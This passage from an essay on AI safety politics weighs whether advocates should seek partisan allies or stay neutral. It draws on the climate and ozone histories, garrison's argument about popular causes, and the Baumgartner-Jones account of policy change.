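Party leaders took opposite sides on AI within hours of Trump's posts, so the resemblance to the climate dispute is strong. The main difference is that no Democrat is as closely identified with AI risk as Gore was with climate change. The best-known people warning about AI risk run companies or are computer scientists, and Trump himself has signed an accord on outside checks. But this difference may not last. McCain and Bush show that prominent Republicans can support action on an issue for twenty years without keeping their party behind it, so Bannon's and Hawley's support today doesn't guarantee the party's.

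These explanations overlap, and two cases are too few to separate them. The effort to protect the ozone layer had a Republican champion, a cheap remedy and a cooperative industry, so we can't tell which of the three it needed.

### Should safety advocates avoid partisan allies?

People in AI safety are often advised to stay out of party politics, in large part because of what happened with climate change. The worry is that if one party came to oppose every safety measure, no rule would outlast the next change of government. On this view, advocates should use language that both sides accept, keep a polite distance from the AI ethics camp because people see it as left-wing, and let experts and companies work out standards before politicians get involved. The asteroid essay's rule against supporting other causes is similar advice.

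garrison, writing on 30 November 2026, thinks that this misunderstands how popular causes behave. Trump gave way on tariffs and on the federal deployment in Minneapolis after Democrats attacked him fiercely, because the policies were unpopular and the attacks hurt. Attacks on Biden over the border didn't make him want a looser one. When Sanders came out against Flock cameras, a brand of police cameras that read number plates, right-wing users shared his post with comments such as "Bernie sucks, but this is based" ("based" is slang for admirable). Many of the largest audiences belong to partisans, garrison adds, and a movement that avoids them gives up those audiences.

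The examples are selective. Carbon regulation was also popular, and polls over many years found that most Americans wanted the government to limit carbon dioxide as a pollutant. It had famous champions too, but the parties still divided over it. garrison's argument covers only issues that are salient as well as popular, and climate may have failed that condition, since voters rarely ranked it near the top. It is doubtful that AI risk meets the condition. Data centres do, judging by the November ballots, but in June few voters put AI among their top issues, even among those who expected AI to cause extinction.

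The tariff case is also easier than the AI case, because Trump's critics wanted him to stop doing something that was raising prices, whereas safety advocates want him to start doing something he expects to hurt the stock market. Garrison admits that getting him to do so would be exceedingly difficult.

One weakness of the advice to stay neutral is that advocates don't control how their opponents describe them. Amodei and Clark both tried to stay out of the party fight, but Trump's allies still circulated the memo attacking effective altruism. The ozone treaty is also weak evidence for neutrality. It succeeded because officials in a Republican administration fought for it inside the government, against colleagues who wanted to do less.

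The two sides agree more than they seem to. garrison wants money and support to go to right-wing groups that worry about AI, and the asteroid essay recommends that advocates deliberately cultivate the right. garrison also thinks such groups would rarely turn down a donor for funding the left as well, unless the donor is as notorious as George Soros.

They disagree about champions on the left, and about whether Sanders's support loses more Republican votes than it gains elsewhere. Merkley and Stecula's work suggests that it could. The Flock replies suggest that it doesn't have to, but a handful of posts can't show what people who didn't reply were thinking. Researchers could settle the question by showing Republicans the same safety bill sponsored by Sanders, by Hawley, by both or by neither. If the version with both did as well as the one with Hawley alone, Sanders's support would do little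 harm as long as a Republican also backed the bill.

The right choice may also depend on how much an advocate thinks is necessary. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones observed that policy usually changes in small steps while a few specialists handle it, and changes suddenly once it becomes a national political fight. An advocate who would be content with audits and incident reports has good reason to keep the subject among specialists. Illinois passed its law that way, with votes from both parties. An advocate who thinks only a halt to the most advanced systems would be enough can't get one by working only with specialists. garrison writes that Trump may be the only person whose decision could be enough to bring about a pause, and nobody can put that kind of pressure on a president without entering politics. But a national fight could also lead to a federal law that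 suddenly wipes out the rules the specialists had won.
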